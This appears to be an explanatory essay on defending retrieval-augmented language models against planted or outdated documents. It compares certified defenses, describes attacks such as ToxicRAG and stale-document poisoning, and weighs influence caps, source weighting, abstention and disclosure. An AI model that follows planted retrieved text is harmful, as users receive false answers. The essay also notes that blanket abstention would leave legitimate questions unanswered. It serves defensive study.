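The running times in the table are relative to ordinary RAG in the same tests.

| Method | What the proof limits | Planted documents covered | Main assumption | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG | The chance that the model reads a planted document | Up to a fifth, when k is large | Planted answers visibly contradict genuine ones, and detector errors are independent | 3.6 times the running time | 60–65% accuracy on Natural Questions under attack, 66% without |
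| Sampling by rank | The chance that planted documents enter more than half of the samples | Any number with a small total weight | Attackers rarely reach high ranks, and the selection step works | 5.3 times the running time | Kept a planted document for 61% of questions at rank 1 and 0.8% at rank 50 |
| RAGPart | Whether the system retrieves a document with added matching words | A few, if most of their fragments are unaltered | Averaging dilutes a single altered fragment | More embeddings to search, no extra model calls | Reduced retrieval of planted text in four kinds of attack, but can't stop false pages on the topic |
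| RAGSentinel | Whether planted documents remain after filtering | Fewer than half | False documents are outliers, and the encoder is hidden from the attacker | About twice the running time | 3–11% attack success with one of ten planted |
| PRA-RAG | The angle by which the combined embedding can turn | One of eight, with groups of three | Most groups contain no planted text | About 6 seconds per question with eight passages | 0–9% attack success, but limits as loose as 134° |
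| DPSparseVoteRAG | The change in any answer's probability | One, with a looser limit for each further document | None about what the documents contain | 30 to 50 copies of the model for every token | 57% accuracy at ε = 10 on well-covered trivia, where the formal limit is almost empty |

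## When one source should decide the answer

An influence cap is a rule that limits how much any one document or source can change an answer. The case for having one rests on two premises:

1. A system often cannot tell from the text alone which of two conflicting documents is right.
2. True claims usually have more independent support than false ones.

If both hold, no single source should be able to overturn what the others agree on.

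The first premise has good support. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes an AI agent with two notes about a service, one listing its port as 8000 and the other, after a later change, as 8080. Both notes match a question about the port almost perfectly. In the paper's tests, contradictions had embeddings closer on average to the original statement's than restatements did, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing does. Software that removes near-duplicates could therefore treat a correction as a duplicate.

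The second premise is often built into the tests. RAMDocs, a dataset from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) that pairs questions with conflicting documents, has an average of 1.77 supporting documents for each correct answer and 0.73 for each wrong one. A system that counts supporting documents has an advantage on such a test, whether or not correct answers also have more support on the web.

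### Four cases

When a journal retracts a paper, one notice contradicts the paper and every article that repeated its findings. Grouping the articles by their original study removes most of the imbalance, but it doesn't make the system prefer the notice. The system has to find the notice and let it decide the answer, because the model's memory of retractions is unreliable. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three offline models on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted.

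Suppose a company changes its phone number and updates its contact page, while a dozen directories still list the old one. The system should use the number on the company's page, because the directories only repeat what the company once told them. But a fraudster's page with a new number would also contradict all twelve directories. The two cases differ in who controls the page, which the system can't determine from the text alone.

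When a single agency reported an event minutes ago, other sources have not had time to confirm it, even if the report is true. The closest large test is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), which put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to six chatbots. Four of them answered more than 90% correctly when given five options. In a one-day comparison, average accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without. Most errors arose because the chatbot did not find the right page, but in 8.2% of errors the model overrode evidence it had retrieved. A strict cap on a single source's influence would probably cause more such errors. The test does not isolate stories with only one source, though. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and still scored 90%, so other pages must have contained most of the facts.

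When an obscure subject has only one page, the page has no existing answer to overturn, so a cap either lets it decide the answer or leaves the question unanswered. A small museum's only web page is in the same position as the pages that Guerra and colleagues planted on invented topics.

The second premise therefore holds for settled facts that many people have checked, such as the height of Everest. It fails when a fact has just changed, when one party determines the fact, or when few people have written about it.

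### Why a cap also blocks corrections

Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a benchmark from Bangladesh's customs rules, which the government often amends. One question is about the value of goods airline crew can bring in duty-free. The limit was $100 in 2012, $300 under rules issued in 2016, 2023 and 2024, and $150 from 2025.

Suppose a system retrieves the four older rules and takes a vote. The $300 limit leads by three votes to one, so no single added document can change the result. This stops a forged rule from changing the answer, but it also stops the genuine 2025 amendment from correcting it. After the amendment is added, $300 still wins with three votes, and the current limit has one. Averaging probabilities has the same effect, because it limits the influence of true and false passages equally.

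Answers should resist manipulation but also respond to new facts, and these goals conflict. Kawada and Kellis measure them separately, by how often a model adopts an incorrect suggestion and how often it adopts a correct one. They point out that a model that defers to every source adopts all their errors, while one that resists every source loses the benefit of having them. A cap based only on the number of documents lowers both rates. Lowering only the rate for incorrect suggestions requires information that distinguishes a forged amendment from a real one, such as proof of who published it.

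The model's memory sometimes supplies that information. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained models to fall back on memory when retrieved text was misleading. On one set of questions with false passages, accuracy was 37%, compared with 20% after standard reinforcement learning and 8% with ordinary prompting. The training did not reduce accuracy when the passages were correct. But memory can't help a model reject a forgery about something that changed after it was trained. The paper calls the opposite danger overcorrection, and its training rewards models for following the passages when, for example, a country has a new capital.

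### What the right document is worth

The customs benchmark shows how much a system could lose by giving documents too little weight. It has 3,050 questions based on 644 official documents. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models, first from memory and then with the correct documents in the input.

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Right from memory | 33.9% |
| Wrong from memory, right with the documents | 37.0% |
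| Wrong both times | 29.2% |

The documents also changed 5.5% of answers from right to wrong. In one case, Gemini correctly answered from memory that a set of rules took effect on 5 June 2016, but answered 2 June when given the document. Overall, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 65.4% (33.9 − 5.5 + 37.0).

These figures can be used to estimate how trustworthy a document must be to be worth using. In the worst case, a false document makes every answer wrong. If a document is genuine with probability r, a system that uses it is then right 65.4% × r of the time, compared with 33.9% from memory, so using the document is better if r is above 52%. If the model already knew 90% of the answers and genuine documents raised that to 95%, r would have to be above 95%. A system therefore has the most reason to trust a lone document on subjects the model knows little about, but those are also the subjects where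 a planted page has the fewest other pages to compete with.

The benchmark measures how much the right documents help, but it doesn't test one document against many. Some questions need several documents, and all the documents are official and cover one area of law in one country. But on questions that a single clause answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 30% correct from memory and 94% when the system retrieved about ten clauses, so one relevant clause among others was usually enough.

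*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* by Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested how single passages affect search agents, using about 25 difficult questions per model. Putting a decisive passage rather than a neutral one in the agent's input raised accuracy by 51 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron. When the right page was only placed first in the search results, the agents often did not open it.

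### When the correct evidence is outnumbered

A majority vote fails when most of the votes are wrong. In an example from *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a system that corrects false statements by voting had the right figure for Mormon membership, 15,882,417, among its candidates. The other candidates outvoted it, and the system answered 64,123.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked at maths problems on which most AI agents were wrong but at least one was right. Auditing the agents' reasoning recovered the right answer in 65% of these cases on one problem set and 82% on another. It also kept more than 90% of the answers that the majority had right. However, a reader can't work out which of two phone numbers is current by reasoning alone, as they could when checking a step in a proof.

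*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested how models respond to retrieved documents, using 317 rules and recommendations that had been reversed in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Across four models, up-to-date documents had their intended effect in 97% to 100% of trials. The same tendency to follow documents therefore produces both the corrections and the errors.

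In one experiment, one current document had the correct evidence and two others were outdated. When the documents were ranked partly by date, the share of correct answers that were overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small without dates, and incorrect dates could favour the outdated documents.

Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a question dated before or after the rule changed. The dates alone made little difference, but when the prompt also said when the old rule stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in 47 to 50. A correction that says what it replaces, and from when, can therefore decide the answer even without a majority of sources. But an attacker can write the same statement. ToxicRAG, the attack by Lu and colleagues, presents its false answers as updates, so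 the statement needs to come from a trusted record and not just from the retrieved page.

### Weighting sources by reliability

One response is to give sources different weights, so that a journal's retraction notice counts for more than ten blog posts. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) found that 13 open models already preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media. But repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse this preference, so enough copies of an old error might still outweigh an official correction. Schuster's remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

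Reliability weights also hurt people who publish true information in less prestigious places. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) gave models one document at a time about fictional subjects. Depending on the model, 70% to 85% of answers were correct with an encyclopedia-style document and 37% to 62% with a social media post, although every document contained the necessary information. An explicit preference for established sites would add to this disadvantage.

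Favouring prominent sources can also hide the source closest to the facts. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answered 79% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. English pages gave the Indian share of the world's merchant seafarers as 10–12%, while the BBC Hindi article gave it as 7%. The researchers attribute such errors mainly to retrieval, but weighting sources by prominence would tend to cause similar errors.

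Giving extra weight to pages on reputable sites protects against unknown websites, but it makes a comment or paid article on a reputable site more valuable to attackers. The system therefore also needs to check who wrote each page.

### Official sources on their own affairs

A narrower rule would let an official source decide facts about itself. This works well for the phone number and the retraction notice, because a company chooses its number and a journal decides whether to retract. In the customs example, the government's 2025 amendment would override its earlier rules, however many other pages repeated them.

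The rule should cover only facts that the source itself decides. A company decides its own phone number, for example, but calling a product safe doesn't make it safe. The rule also doesn't apply to a news agency's report of an earthquake, because the agency only observes the event. The system must identify the official site by some means other than the page's own claim, such as a business register or a long-standing domain record, and even then someone could hack the site.

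### Declining to answer

When only one source supports a claim, a system could instead say that it doesn't know. Models differ greatly in how readily they do this. Pagadala and colleagues gave four open models passages that were on topic but lacked the correct answer. Gemma abstained in 57.8% of responses, Qwen3.5 in 41.8%, gpt-oss in 31.9% and Nemotron in 0.6%. When the passages included the answer, no model abstained in more than 2.4% of responses. The models had previously got all of these questions wrong, and most prompts also contained a wrong suggestion, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

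The results show that some models can recognise when evidence is missing. Refusing to use evidence because it comes from one source is a different policy, and it would leave questions about the museum's opening hours and the agency's first report unanswered. Abstaining helps a system avoid false answers, but abstaining alone doesn't let it respond to new facts. The policy would also let an attacker who can't make the system give a false answer plant a contradiction to make it give none, as some of the attacks in the earlier benchmark were designed to do.

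### Telling the reader

If the system discloses where a claim came from, it can keep the claim and let readers judge it. It might tell them that only one agency has reported an event, or that a number comes from the company's own site. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to its evidence and show contradictions instead of hiding them.

The chatbots in the BBC test averaged 1.3 to 4.0 links per answer, depending on the model, but the number of links does not show how many independent sources support a particular claim. In the NewsGuard audit of partisan websites, chatbots almost never mentioned a cited site's slant. Neither study measured how often chatbots warn that a claim has a single source.

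Readers may not notice the problem from links alone. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but people who checked them trusted the answers less. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered fewer health questions correctly after seeing an incorrect AI Overview, and they opened few pages.

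To warn readers that a claim rests on a single source, a plain sentence beside the claim, with the relevant passage, seems more promising than another link. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied less on an AI answer when they saw the retrieved passages and more when they saw an explanation written by a model. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) concludes that sources are necessary but not sufficient, and its interview participants suggested showing short excerpts. Neither study tested a single-source warning.

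### Caps that depend on the cost of errors

A system might let one page recommend a restaurant but require more support for a drug dose. Let p be the probability that a lone source is right when it contradicts the others. Let F be the cost of following it when it is false, and M the cost of ignoring it when it is true. Following the source has the lower expected cost if

p > F / (F + M).

For the restaurant, the harm from accepting a false claim (F) may be about equal to the harm from rejecting a true one (M), so the probability that the source is right (p) has to be above 50%. For a new customer-service number, F may be much larger than M, because a false number could connect the caller to a fraudster, while an old one may only waste a call. If F is nine times M, p has to be above 90%.

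High stakes do not always justify a stricter cap, because missing a true warning, such as a regulator's notice that a common dose is dangerous, can do as much harm as believing a false one. If F and M are equally large, the threshold is back at one half. Old medical advice also persists. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed models to follow the document, outdated medical text overturned 85% to 91% of correct answers from the two largest open models they tested. A strict cap would stop a single outdated page from doing this, but it would also delay the system's response to the first notice that the advice had changed. Checking that such a notice came from the regulator would lower the risk of accepting a forgery without requiring a second source to repeat the warning.
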